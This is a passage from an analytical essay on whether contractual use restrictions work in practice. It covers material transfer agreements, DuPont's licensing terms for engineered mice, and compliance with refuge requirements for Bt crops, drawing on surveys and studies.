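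A provider that investigates misuse more closely will also appear to have more of it. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook investigated its app developers and by September 2019 had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. Many of the apps were unfinished or belonged to developers who had not answered Facebook's questions, so the total is a poor measure of how many had misused data. It also doesn't show that developers behaved worse in 2019 than in 2014, when Facebook barely checked.

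Even a complete count would give only a compliance rate, not the effect of vetting. Most approved researchers are academics planning health studies, who would have had little interest in selling records even if anyone could download them. Vetting also turns some people away, and nobody knows what they would have done with the data. We also can't directly compare the NIH record with the 18 of 21 repositories that dropped Microsoft's restriction, because that total covers only people who chose to republish something and leaves out the many researchers who downloaded MS-Celeb-1M and kept it to themselves.

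Inspections could replace some of the guesswork about compliance. UK Biobank's agreement lets it audit whether institutions have deleted their data, and its Oversight Committee recommended that it do so, starting from an assessment of risk. This approach makes sense for finding the most dangerous copies, but it would probably overstate how many institutions still hold the data, because auditors would visit the most worrying ones first. If UK Biobank also inspected a random sample of a few dozen of the 700 institutions, it could estimate that number much better.

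## Material transfer agreements and patented laboratory mice

A laboratory that wants a particular strain of engineered mouse has to get live animals from somebody who keeps them, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset can pass it on in minutes. In the 1990s, creating a strain from scratch took at least 18 months. The owner of a mouse, cell line or bacterial strain can therefore refuse to supply it, which gives the owner some control even over people who would ignore a contract.

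### What the agreements restrict

*Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements* (Bubela, Guebert and Mishra, 2015) describes the usual terms of a material transfer agreement (MTA). Besides the limits on human use and onward sharing mentioned earlier, an MTA may restrict the material to non-commercial research or to the study of one disease. Some MTAs also contain reach-through terms, which give the provider rights in whatever the recipient invents with the material, such as a share of the royalties.

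Researchers seldom have the authority to sign contracts for their university, so its technology transfer office usually negotiates and signs the agreement. The person doing the experiments may therefore know little about the terms. The office also has conflicting duties, to earn money from the university's discoveries and to help scientists share them.

In 1995, NIH tried to simplify transfers with a standard agreement, which 532 institutions had joined by the time Bubela and colleagues wrote. Members can transfer a material by signing a short letter. The recipient may use it for teaching and academic research, but may not use it in human subjects or give it to anyone outside the laboratory. The agreement does not restrict publication. Negotiated agreements can be much stricter. In a 2004 survey of American biomedical researchers, 29 percent of the MTAs that respondents had completed contained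 reach-through claims and 26 percent restricted publication.

### Patents and physical control

That survey was mainly about patents, which also limit what scientists may do with a research tool. In 2002 a federal appeals court had made clear that US patent law has no general exemption for academic research. In *Where Excludability Matters*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2007) examined whether patents were hindering scientists' work. They mailed a questionnaire to 1,125 randomly chosen researchers at universities, government laboratories and nonprofit institutes. They received 414 replies, a response rate of 40 percent after excluding people who were ineligible or unreachable. In a sample they checked, respondents and non-respondents had similar numbers of patents and publications. They also heard from 93 scientists working on three proteins that had attracted many patents and a lot of commercial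 interest.

Only 5 percent of the random sample regularly checked whether the knowledge they were using was patented. Institutions had told 22 percent of the respondents to respect patents, but this made little difference. Of those who had been told, 5.9 percent checked for patents, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had not. In the recruiter experiment described earlier, a reminder had a large effect, but it came from the firm that held the contract and referred to obligations the recruiters had personally agreed to by signing. A general notice from an employer's legal office is probably much easier to ignore.

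Of the 381 scientists who answered the question, 32 believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Five of the 32 had delayed an experiment by more than a month because of a patent and four had changed their approach, but nobody had abandoned a line of research.

Missing materials caused much more trouble than patents did. Nineteen percent of respondents said that the supplier had refused their most recent request for a material. In a single year, about one scientist in six had a project delayed by more than a month because other academics delivered materials late, and about one in 14 abandoned a project because another academic did not supply a material. The gap was just as clear in the three heavily patented fields, where 3 percent had stopped a project because of a patent in the past two years and 30 percent had not received the last material they asked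 for. These figures come from requesters. Suppliers reported about half as many refusals, so the true refusal rate probably lies in between.

A patent on the material did not make a refusal more likely. Scientists had more trouble getting a material when many laboratories were competing in the same field, or when the material was a drug. Scientists who were asked for materials refused more often if they had business interests in their own research or received many requests relative to their funding.

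Walsh and colleagues conclude that physical control excludes people more effectively than a legal right does. The owner of a mouse strain can keep it from a laboratory by ignoring an emailed request, whereas a patent holder has to discover the infringement and then pay for a lawsuit, probably against a scientist who has earned nothing from it.

Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, uses the term "burden of inertia" for this difference between patents and materials. A patent owner must act to stop a use, whereas a user must act to obtain a material. High costs therefore favor the party that doesn't have to act. She reads the surveys as showing that academics typically ignore patents and mostly get away with it, because owners rarely find it worthwhile to pursue them. She cites German interviews in which respondents admitted that infringement went on "behind locked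 laboratory doors."

However, the survey's evidence on materials concerns refusals, so it does not show whether scientists who receive materials obey the terms. Once the cells are growing in the recipient's laboratory, the provider, much like the patent holder, has to discover a breach before it can act. It can refuse the next request, but a recipient who can breed more mice or grow more cells may not need to make one.

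Eisenberg also warns against concluding that patents have little effect on anyone. Surveys of individual scientists don't capture demand letters sent to a university's lawyers or projects that a company never starts. Patent lawyers told interviewers that a field crowded with patents could deter a firm from entering. Genetic testing is the clearest exception. In a telephone survey of 132 directors of US testing laboratories, 65 percent said that a patent or license holder had contacted them about possible infringement. A quarter had stopped offering a test because of a patent or license, and 53 percent had decided not to develop one. Many of these laboratories were in universities and hospitals, but they behaved quite differently from researchers whose infringement nobody could see. The laboratories advertise a service and charge for it, so patent holders can find them easily and have more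 reason to sue.

### Scientists who skip the agreement

Scientists ignore MTA requirements too, though less often than they ignore patents. Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014), in *Codifying Collegiality*, surveyed life scientists at leading US research institutions in 2013 and received 1,165 completed questionnaires (a 41 percent response rate). They asked about journal and funder rules that require scientists to share, and university rules that require an MTA before they do.

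Most scientists said they followed the sharing rules. When a journal required it, 92 percent said they always submitted a detailed description of their methods, 89 percent always submitted their data as an online supplement, and 83 percent always deposited biological materials in a repository. Of the geneticists required to deposit data from whole-genome studies, 96 percent said they did so.

Pham-Kanter and colleagues call it a puzzle that compliance was high without much threat of sanctions. Only 4 percent of respondents had ever complained to a funder, journal or professional association about a colleague who failed to share, and 17 percent had stopped collaborating with such a colleague. Compliance may have been high partly because a journal can hold back a paper until the authors send the files, so it doesn't need to punish anybody afterward. Some authors may also have complied in form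 only, by posting data too disorganized to use.

High compliance is again weak evidence that a policy changed behavior. Only 35 percent of respondents thought that journals' policies had encouraged sharing, and 55 percent thought they had made no difference. More respondents, 65 percent, thought NIH's policies had increased sharing. These are opinions, but they suggest that many scientists who met the journals' rules would have shared anyway.

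Researchers were less likely to follow their universities' rules. Twenty-four percent of respondents admitted to sometimes or always sharing data or materials without an MTA that they knew their institution required. Another 10 percent did so rarely, and 9 percent were not aware of the policy. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to underreport breaking rules even in anonymous surveys.

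Most of the scientists who shared materials without an MTA did so to avoid paperwork. When asked why, 85 percent cited the time an MTA takes and 82 percent the red tape, while 48 percent objected to the restrictions on principle. The scientists had broken their employer's rule, but the colleagues who received the materials had not breached a contract, because they had never signed one. The materials then had no written restrictions attached, like an AI dataset that has lost its license label.

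An easier procedure might fix part of this. Addgene, a nonprofit repository, distributes plasmids, the small loops of DNA that biologists use to move genes between cells. It offers one standard agreement that the recipient's institution can sign online but cannot edit. *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials* (Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues, 2018), which had a co-author who worked for Addgene, reports that these agreements took two days on average and that the repository had handled more than 200,000 of them. Addgene also records who has received each item, so a provider with a complaint would at least know where to start. But these records don't show what a laboratory did with a plasmid or whether it gave some to another laboratory.

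### Lawsuits over MTAs

Only a tiny fraction of these agreements reach a court. Bubela and colleagues searched databases of American, British and European cases and found only 24 disputes involving an MTA. Of the 23 they sorted by type, four were claims that the agreement had been breached, one was a related claim that the recipient had profited unjustly, and 18 involved the MTA only as evidence in a larger dispute, such as one over who owned a patent.

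Bubela and colleagues think the low number is more likely because universities lack the staff to monitor their agreements and most materials aren't worth a lawsuit than because MTAs prevent breaches. Nielsen and colleagues also think providers will probably monitor very few MTAs, and they consider the chance of a suit to enforce one remote. The search would have missed disputes that ended in a letter of complaint or a private settlement, so it is better evidence about p, the chance of getting caught and sued, than about how many recipients broke their terms.

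The few recorded disputes show that a clearly worded restriction can still fail. In one, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh used an approved account to order bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a large supplier of microbes and cells, for a colleague at an institution the supplier had not approved. The MTA forbade such transfers, and federal prosecutors treated the order as mail fraud. In 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment for lack of evidence of misrepresentation, and noted that it did not allege that either researcher knew about the transfer restriction. Their ignorance is quite believable given how universities sign these agreements.

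In another case, an employee of Upstate Medical University in New York founded a company to sell and ship the university's mice without complying with its MTAs. The university tried to dismiss him. In 2013 a judge decided he should be suspended instead, because he had not intended to profit personally and administrators had known what he was doing. The university had apparently tolerated the breach for some time before objecting.

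A costlier dispute arose over an MTA between St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and the University of Pennsylvania. The agreement covered a chimeric antigen receptor, an engineered protein that directs immune cells to attack cancer. The dispute began after Penn, the recipient, moved from laboratory work to treating patients and nobody updated the agreement's definition of a modified version. The two institutions went to court and settled in 2015. Bubela and colleagues recommend that agreements for materials with clinical or commercial potential require both sides to renegotiate if the purpose changes. That could avoid a dispute over definitions, although it still depends on the recipient to disclose the change.

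Audits would rely less on the recipient's honesty. *Forcing a square into a circle* (2024), a critique of South Africa's draft standard agreement for human samples, recommends giving either party the right to audit the other's compliance. A right to audit helps only if the provider uses it, as UK Biobank's experience with expired data agreements suggests.

### DuPont's terms for engineered mice

The best available evidence, from the licensing of two kinds of engineered mouse, suggests that restrictive terms have more than a slight effect on academic research, even with so little monitoring.

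Philip Leder's laboratory at Harvard developed the OncoMouse in the early 1980s by inserting a gene that made mice prone to cancer, which allowed scientists to study tumors and test treatments. DuPont had given Harvard $6 million to support Leder's research and received an exclusive license in return. The resulting patents covered almost any nonhuman mammal with an added cancer-causing gene, so a laboratory that made its own mouse would probably still infringe. DuPont also owned the patent on Cre-lox, a method its scientists had developed for switching off a gene in one tissue while leaving it active elsewhere.

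DuPont's terms for OncoMice, as Eisenberg describes them, were unusually demanding for academics. Scientists paid $50 for a mouse, could not breed it or share it with others, had to report their results to DuPont every year, and gave DuPont rights in any discoveries they made with it. Some scientists responded with what Eisenberg calls "civil disobedience". They knowingly disregarded the patent by making their own mice, and urged their universities not to sign.

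The protest worked much better for OncoMice than for Cre-lox mice. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine that breeds and distributes research mice, announced in 1992 that it would supply OncoMice without a license. It did not supply Cre-lox mice. A scientist who wanted one had to find a colleague willing to share, and that colleague might expect co-authorship in exchange. Very few institutions signed DuPont's license for either kind.

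After pressure from scientists, NIH negotiated easier terms. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that NIH's director, Harold Varmus, announced the Cre-lox agreement in August 1998 and that the Jackson Laboratory obtained permission to breed and distribute the mice. The OncoMouse agreement followed in July 1999. Academics no longer had to pay royalties or give DuPont a claim on their discoveries. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), they only had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

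### What happened when the terms were relaxed

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the two agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a new mouse strain normally publish a paper describing it, and later users normally cite that paper. The researchers counted yearly citations through 2006 for 2,171 such papers published from 1987 to 1998. Of these, 102 described OncoMice and 28 described Cre-lox mice.

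The other papers served as a comparison group. Most described knock-out mice, in which scientists have deleted a gene, and the rest described strains with natural mutations. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it against researchers, so the DuPont agreements changed nothing for people who used knock-out mice.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Because the researchers' model works in proportions, the basic calculation is

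effect = (affected papers after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison papers after ÷ before)

Suppose the average comparison paper received 20 citations a year before the agreements and 16 afterward, as scientists moved on to newer strains, while the average affected paper went from 10 to 10.4. The affected papers gained 4 percent, but without the agreements they would presumably also have lost 20 percent. The effect is 1.04 ÷ 0.8 = 1.3, or 30 percent more citations than expected. The actual model also adjusted for each paper's usual popularity, its age and the calendar year. It estimated the effects in the year of each agreement and the year after separately, because new experiments take time to reach print.

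The actual estimate was also 30 percent. The increase was 22 percent in the three years after that initial period and 43 percent later.

| Type of mouse | Enforcement before the agreements | How academics could get the mice | Change in yearly citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | None against researchers | Jackson Laboratory, at about cost | Comparison group |
| OncoMouse | DuPont required a license | Colleagues, or the Jackson Laboratory without a license | 27% increase |
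| Cre-lox | DuPont required a license | Colleagues only | 47% increase |

If lifting the restrictions raised citations for OncoMice by 27 percent, citations under the restrictions were 1 ÷ 1.27, or 79 percent, of what they would otherwise have been, a reduction of about 21 percent. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 32 percent for Cre-lox mice. Both estimates assume that lifting the restrictions exactly reversed the effect of imposing them, which nobody tested.

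The Cre-lox figure reflects two changes, because scientists got easier terms and a convenient supplier at about the same time. The OncoMouse figure is better evidence about the terms themselves because the Jackson Laboratory was already supplying those mice. The terms apparently still deterred researchers, even though a respected institution openly defied them and many individuals quietly infringed. Murray and colleagues report that most researchers and their universities were wary of the legal risk.

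That wariness seems to have depended on the kind of research. After the agreements, citations to OncoMouse papers rose in applied research journals, while citations to Cre-lox papers rose in basic research journals. Scientists could already use an OncoMouse for basic work without attracting much attention, but research closer to a marketable treatment gave DuPont more reason to make a claim. Even basic researchers had struggled to get Cre-lox mice. So the people who ignored DuPont's OncoMouse terms may still have avoided the uses most likely to provoke a lawsuit, much as the deterrence model would predict.

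Newcomers accounted for most of the increase. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse's paper before rose by 38 percent, against a statistically insignificant 13 percent among those who had. The subjects of the citing papers also changed. In *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides on the study, Aghion (2016) reports a 26 percent increase in subject keywords that had not appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse, and no significant change in keywords that had. Laboratories with an established line of research could often find a way to get their mice, but the terms did more to discourage researchers from other fields who wanted to try ideas that might not work.

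The estimates have weaknesses. There were only 28 Cre-lox papers, and a citation doesn't prove that a scientist used the mouse. Some scientists who had used OncoMice without a license may also have been reluctant to say so in print, so part of the later increase may reflect greater candor rather than more experiments. When the researchers allowed the affected papers to follow their own long-term trend, the immediate jump shrank to about 15 percent, followed by further growth of about 5 percent a year. The affected papers had not been on a different trend before the agreements, which makes it less likely that DuPont's mice were already becoming more popular.

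Almost all the research that DuPont's terms discouraged was legitimate. Of the citing papers, 97.5 percent had at least one author at a public institution, and citations in leading journals rose by 41 percent. According to *OncoMouse® Agreement*, the NIH notice announcing the deal, DuPont would still be able to earn money from commercial applications. DuPont could therefore have protected its commercial market from the start with terms that let academics work freely. In the published version of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also found that the easier terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

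The OncoMouse agreement still restricted use, and the two sides soon disagreed about what the restriction meant. Academics could use the mice for free unless the work had a commercial purpose or was for the "direct benefit" of a company. According to Blaug, Chien and Shuster (2004), in *Managing Innovation*, DuPont applied this wording to company-sponsored university research and demanded separate licenses for it. The University of California replied that such research directly benefited the university, which kept the patents and the freedom to publish. It also said that DuPont's fees were often far larger than the sponsorship. NIH sided with the university in October 2003, but by June 2004 DuPont had still not accepted that the free terms covered sponsored research.

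## Contracts that bind farmers who plant engineered seed

Soybeans produce offspring as useful as the parent plants, so a farmer could in principle buy engineered seed once and replant part of every harvest. American seed companies forbid this by contract. Monsanto (part of Bayer since 2018), which introduced herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1996, had buyers sign an agreement to use the seed for a single commercial crop. Buyers could sell the harvest as food or feed, but could not plant any of it the next year or give it to someone else to plant.

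Bt crops contain genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and produce proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetles. To keep resistant insects from taking over, buyers must also agree to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary crop near the Bt crop. Unlike the ban on replanting, which protects the seller's revenue, the refuge protects everyone nearby who relies on Bt, including organic farmers who spray it on their fields, because insects fly from farm to farm.

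The refuge duty comes from a government rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers Bt crops as pesticides and sets conditions for the companies that sell them. EPA's *Terms and Conditions for Bt Corn Registrations* (2010) require each company to have its customers sign a binding agreement and to check whether they comply. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, the standard agreement called for a refuge of at least 20 percent of a farm's corn, within half a mile of the Bt corn.

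### How a refuge slows resistance

An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Porter, Santiago-González and Vyavhare explain in *Refuge Requirements for Texas Bt Corn Targeted at Caterpillar Pests* (2024) that the refuge strategy assumes that when a new Bt protein arrives, nearly every insect has two susceptible copies, a few have one resistant copy, and almost none have two. The crop should produce enough of the protein to kill insects with one resistant copy, so that only those with two survive. If a survivor then mates with a susceptible insect from the refuge, each of their offspring has one resistant copy, and the Bt crop kills most of them.

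Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant and insects mate at random. One insect in a million then has two resistant copies (0.001 × 0.001). If 10 million caterpillars hatch and 8 million of them are on Bt corn, about eight survive there. Even if only a tenth of the 2 million in the refuge reach adulthood, each survivor from the Bt corn has about 25,000 potential mates from the refuge, nearly all fully susceptible. Without a refuge, the survivors could mate only with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant.

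The strategy works less well when the crop's dose is too low to kill insects that carry one copy of a resistance gene. Hamby and Dively, entomologists at the University of Maryland, wrote in 2020 that Bt corn still completely controlled the European corn borer in the United States, but that some Bt proteins never reached a high dose against the corn earworm. Resistance in a pest like the earworm therefore does not prove that growers broke their agreements.

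Planting a refuge can reduce a grower's harvest that same season, because pests can damage the unprotected plants. Much of the benefit goes to neighbors or arrives years later. A self-interested grower therefore has an incentive to skip the refuge, particularly if other farms nearby still grow ordinary corn.

### Measuring refuge compliance

Estimates of refuge compliance vary widely, partly because researchers and companies have measured different things.

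| Measurement | Who or what it covered | What counted as compliance | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed companies' phone surveys, 2000–2005 | Growers with at least 200 acres of corn (100 in the South) | Large enough refuge | 86–92% |
| Seed companies' farm visits, 2004–2006 | Customers growing corn protected against corn borers | Refuge large enough and close enough | 94–96% |
| Federal farm statistics, 2002 | Midwestern farms of all sizes | Large enough refuge | 79–81% |
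| Mail survey, 2003 | Minnesota and Wisconsin farms of all sizes | Refuge large enough and correctly placed | 72–76% |
| Field maps, 1998–2003 | Bt cotton in six Arizona regions | Refuge rules for cotton | Above 88% in five of six years |
| Seed companies' internet surveys, 2008 | Growers of three types of Bt corn | Large enough refuge | 72–78% |
| Seed companies' surveys, 2011–2016 | Corn growers who had to plant a separate refuge | Planted the refuge | 54–89% |

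The federal statistics come from a survey in which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks farmers how many acres of each crop they planted. For *Planting Trouble*, a 2003 report for the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, Jaffe obtained the 2002 figures through a freedom-of-information request. In Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska, 19 percent of farms with Bt corn, or almost 10,000 farms, had too small a refuge, and most of those had none. In a later update covering 10 Midwestern states, the share was 21 percent.

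Farm size explains much of the gap between these figures and the phone surveys, which left out small farms. Among farms with less than 200 acres of corn in the three states, 28 percent broke the size rule. The overall figure was 19 percent, so the rate among larger farms must have been lower, which would bring it closer to the 14 percent that the companies' survey found that year. Small farms matter less for resistance because they grow less corn, but a survey that omits them can't measure compliance among growers in general.

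The mail survey counted growers as compliant only if they met the rules on both size and placement. In Minnesota, 85.1 percent met the size rule and 89.9 percent the placement rules, but only 75.7 percent met both. The combined rate would have been about 85 percent if every grower who broke the placement rules had also broken the size rule, and 75 percent if no grower had broken both. The actual rate is very close to the second figure, so growers who broke one rule usually followed the other. The pattern was the same in Wisconsin, where 71.8 percent met both. Reporting compliance with each rule separately therefore understates how many growers broke at least one.

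The companies' farm visits found much higher compliance, even though they also covered both refuge size and distance. *Complacency on the Farm* (Jaffe 2009) suggests that company representatives gave growers the benefit of the doubt because they did not want to lose customers. The companies also chose which farms to visit and did not publish their criteria. Growers answering a phone survey also had reasons to overstate the size of their refuges, and the mail survey and the federal statistics relied on farmers' reports too.

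*Long-term evaluation of compliance with refuge requirements for Bt cotton* (2005) relied less on growers' memories and used digital maps to compare the locations of Bt and ordinary cotton in Arizona. The high compliance rate there is not directly comparable with the rates in the corn surveys. *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports compliance in 70 to 100 percent of Arizona's Bt cotton fields, depending on the region. By that measure, a farmer with 10 fields and one violation would be 90 percent compliant, but a survey of farms would count the same farmer as noncompliant. One option in Arizona also required a refuge of only 5 percent of the Bt field's area, which is much easier to provide than 20 percent.

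### The decline after 2005

Jaffe's later report used the companies' annual submissions to the EPA. Among growers of corn protected against corn borers, 92 percent met the size rule in 2005, but only 78 percent did in 2008. Compliance was worse for "stacked" corn, which kills both corn borers and rootworms (beetle larvae that eat the roots). In 2008, 72 percent of stacked corn growers met the size rule and 66 percent met the distance rule. At most 66 percent could have met both, and the figure could have been as low as about 40 percent if few growers broke both rules, as in Minnesota.

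The companies switched from telephone to internet surveys in 2007, just as compliance fell, and they acknowledged that the change might explain part of the drop. But their farm visits, which continued throughout, also showed compliance for corn-borer corn falling from 96 percent in 2006 to 86 percent in 2008, so at least some of the decline was probably real. Stacked corn may have contributed by confusing growers, because its distance rules differed from those for the older seed.

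Jaffe estimates that the area out of compliance rose from 2.29 million acres in 2005 to 13.23 million in 2008, almost 15 percent of all US corn. The 2008 figure is 27 percent of the 49 million acres of Bt corn, so it appears to count every Bt acre on a noncompliant farm, including farms that fell just short of the required refuge. The estimate also depends on these farms being of average size, although small farms complied less often. The increase is still worrying because Bt corn rose from 35 to 57 percent of the US crop over the same three years, so growers who had relied on a neighbor's ordinary corn to supply susceptible insects had fewer such neighbors.

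Unglesbee reports in *EPA Proposes New Bt Crop Regulation to Slow Insect Resistance* that between 11 and 46 percent of corn growers in industry surveys from 2011 to 2016 did not plant the separate refuges required of them. Many Midwestern farmers had by then bought seed with the refuge mixed in and no longer needed a separate one. The growers still subject to the rule were increasingly in southern cotton-growing areas, which Porter and colleagues describe as having a history of very low compliance. The survey range therefore does not necessarily mean that the same growers had become less careful.

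### What growers would have planted anyway

Many of the growers who met the size rule in 2003 did not want to plant as much Bt corn as it allowed. In the mail survey, those in Minnesota planted an average of 52 percent of their corn as Bt, and those in Wisconsin 41 percent, against a limit of 80 percent. Bt seed cost more, and corn borers were not a serious problem on every farm. A Wisconsin farmer who wanted Bt seed on 40 percent of the land would have had a refuge three times the required size even without a contract.

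The averages do not show how many growers the rule restrained. Minnesota's compliant growers would also have averaged 52 percent Bt corn if half had planted 24 percent and the other half exactly 80 percent, and the rule might have restrained everyone in the second half. A cluster of farms just below the limit would suggest a large effect. The average is compatible with such a cluster, but it makes it unlikely that the rule restrained all the growers who obeyed it.

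Growers who did not know about the rule provide a rough comparison group. In Minnesota, 75 percent of them met the size requirement, compared with 87 percent of growers who knew about it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Wisconsin, the figures were 52 and 92 percent. The comparison includes only a few dozen unaware growers across both states, and they tended to have smaller farms, which complied less often for other reasons too. Some may also have claimed ignorance to excuse a violation. Still, the Wisconsin result suggests that knowing about the rule led some growers to comply.

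The companies' 2002 phone survey is consistent with the Minnesota results. Although 86 percent of growers had a large enough refuge, only 42 percent could state the minimum size. Some of the others may have followed a seed dealer's advice without remembering the number, but many probably complied by accident.

Exempting some farmers from a rule can also raise the reported compliance rate. *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, a European Food Safety Authority review of Bt corn in the European Union, cites a Spanish survey with a compliance rate of 97.6 percent. That rate counts as compliant the farmers who planted no refuge because they grew less than five hectares of Bt corn. The authority argues that these farmers should still have had a refuge wherever neighboring fields together exceeded that limit.

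As Bt corn became more popular in the United States, the 20 percent refuge required more growers to plant less of it than they wanted. The rule may therefore have had a larger effect in 2008, when about a quarter of growers broke it, than in 2003, when far fewer did. By contrast, the early whaling treaties had high compliance but little effect.

### Inspections and loss of seed access

The main penalty for breaking the refuge rule is losing access to Bt seed. From the early 2000s, the EPA told companies to refuse seed to growers who were significantly out of compliance two years in a row. The companies reported that their representatives found 541 significant violations from 2003 to 2007, but only three growers lost access. The companies said all the other first-time violators had corrected the problem by the next year.

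If that is true, a visit and a warning worked very well for the growers who received them. However, the people judging the correction worked for or with the companies selling the seed. Most violators also never received a visit. In 2004 the companies checked 2,130 farms nationwide, while Jaffe's 2002 figures imply that Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska alone had about 51,000 farms with Bt corn. The chance of a visit was therefore below about 4 percent, and a first violation led only to a follow-up visit. In terms of the deterrence model, growers valued continued access highly but had little reason to expect to lose it.

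In the mail survey, about a quarter of growers thought others broke the rules because nobody enforced them. About 40 percent blamed the trouble of changing seed in the planter, and a similar share said growers relied on their neighbors' fields.

In 2010 the EPA acknowledged reports that compliance was falling and strengthened the checks. Independent assessors took over first-time visits and repeat visits to violators, and companies had to focus about two-thirds of their visits on regions with the greatest risk of resistance. Seed bags had to state the refuge size. A grower would lose access to the company's Bt corn for the next season after two significant violations in five years, rather than in two consecutive years.

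These changes fixed only some of the weaknesses Jaffe had identified. The annual survey still excluded small farms, although farm visits did not. Growers also still faced no direct fine, and Porter and colleagues report that this remained true in January 2024.

### Refuge in a bag

Seed companies made compliance almost automatic by mixing ordinary seed into each bag of Bt seed. Growers who use this "refuge in a bag" cannot forget to plant the refuge or put it in the wrong place. AgWeb's *Refuge on the Rise* reports that the share of surveyed growers using only premixed seed rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 47 percent in 2014.

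But the bag usually contains only 5 percent ordinary seed, so part of the improvement came from a less demanding requirement. Mixed plants can also be a poorer refuge, because pollen from Bt corn reaches the ears of ordinary plants nearby and caterpillars that feed on those ears may eat some of the toxin. Porter and colleagues therefore consider separate blocks better for delaying resistance in caterpillars, but they recommend mixed seed for rootworms. *Seeds of Change* describes the choice as one between mixed seed, which may work less well because of how larvae behave, and separate blocks, which farmers are less likely to plant as required.

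In the South, mixed seed alone does not satisfy the refuge rule. Corn earworms survive the winter there and feed on both Bt corn and Bt cotton, so successive generations face the same toxins. Texas growers in the cotton zone may buy mixed seed but must still plant a separate 20 percent refuge, which removes most of the mixed seed's convenience.

NC State's *Study IDs Ways to Encourage ‘Refuge’ Planting, Slowing Resistance to Bt Crops* describes a survey of corn growers in North Carolina, another state in that zone. Only about 40 percent planned to plant a refuge, and about a quarter were unsure. Entomologist Dominic Reisig gave some of them a short talk on why refuges matter. The talk improved their understanding immediately afterward but did not make them more likely to plan a refuge. Growers said they would respond to rebates on ordinary seed and to better-yielding varieties, but not to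 stricter enforcement or pressure from other farmers. People would likely prefer a rebate to an inspection anyway, so these answers are weak evidence that enforcement would fail.

### Proposals to tighten the rules

In September 2020 the EPA proposed stricter measures for separate refuges. Unglesbee reports that a company would have to visit every farm that bought seed requiring one. Growers in the cotton zone who skipped the refuge for one year would lose access to that company's Bt corn for two years. Seed dealers would lose their supply if fewer than 95 percent of their customers signed agreements, and companies would have to offer high-quality ordinary seed. The EPA also wanted to double the ordinary seed in premixed bags to 10 percent and phase out some varieties that insects had begun to resist.

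Southern growers had faced only a small risk of inspection, and these measures would have made a penalty nearly certain. But much of the proposal drew objections. The National Corn Growers Association (NCGA 2020) opposed the 10 percent requirement because the EPA had not shown how it would affect resistance. The USDA also thought it could hurt Corn Belt growers for whom the earworm was not a serious pest, according to Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits*. Kansas State University's *EPA proposes changes to address Bt resistance in corn ear pests* describes a later version that kept the 10 percent figure and closer monitoring in the cotton zone but dropped the phase-out of varieties with several Bt proteins. The EPA was still negotiating that version with the seed industry.

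A more recent EPA proposal would require growers to buy refuge seed when they buy Bt seed. NC State's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn*, about an April 2026 paper by Reisig and sociologist Katherine Dentzman, calls this a step in the right direction but says it still puts too much responsibility on growers. Good ordinary seed is scarce, and seed companies have little incentive to promote it. The industry also needs about five years to bring a new variety to market.

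Buying refuge seed makes it easier to plant a refuge but doesn't ensure that a grower will. Indian companies long sold Bt cotton seed with a separate packet of ordinary seed, which many farmers didn't plant. American growers would have paid for the refuge seed, so they might be less willing to waste it, but they could still return it, sell it or plant it in the wrong place.

### Pink bollworm in Arizona and India

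The best-known comparison of plentiful and scarce refuges involves the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds on cotton. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that most Arizona growers complied with the refuge rule from 1996 to 2005. Ordinary cotton made up more than 25 percent of the state's cotton area every year, and the insect remained susceptible to Bt. In India, where refuges were scarce, the bollworm became resistant to both Bt proteins in the country's main cotton varieties.

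The contrast supports the theory behind refuges, but it does not isolate the effect of the contracts. Arizona's total refuge area was well above the 5 percent minimum under one of the options, so many growers were probably planting ordinary cotton for reasons other than the contracts. The insects' biology also helped delay resistance, because resistant bollworms in Arizona did worse than susceptible ones on ordinary cotton and were only partly resistant to Bt cotton.

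From the mid-2000s, Arizona growers also took part in a program that combined widespread Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths. The program eventually eradicated the pest from the region. The sterile moths took over much of the refuges' role, because a resistant moth that mated with one would leave no offspring.

Indian farmers often grow cotton over a longer season, which gives the insect more generations in which to evolve resistance. Most also plant hybrids whose bolls contain some seeds with the Bt protein and some without, which may help partly resistant caterpillars survive. Farms are small and numerous, so inspections would cost far more per acre than in Arizona.

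*Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019) reports that farmers in China unintentionally reversed an early rise in resistance by planting second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, apparently because it benefited them in the short term. A quarter of these plants inherited no Bt gene, so every field contained a 25 percent refuge. No contract required this refuge, and a typical American agreement would have forbidden farmers to save such seed.

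For pests in general, the European Food Safety Authority's review concludes that low refuge compliance contributed to several cases of resistance. That conclusion is reasonable, but other conditions usually differed too, including the toxin dose and how much Bt crop farmers planted.

### Replanting saved seed

The ban on replanting matters mostly for crops such as soybeans, whose offspring closely resemble their parents. Corn growers usually buy new hybrid seed every year because the next generation yields less, so few would replant even without the ban.

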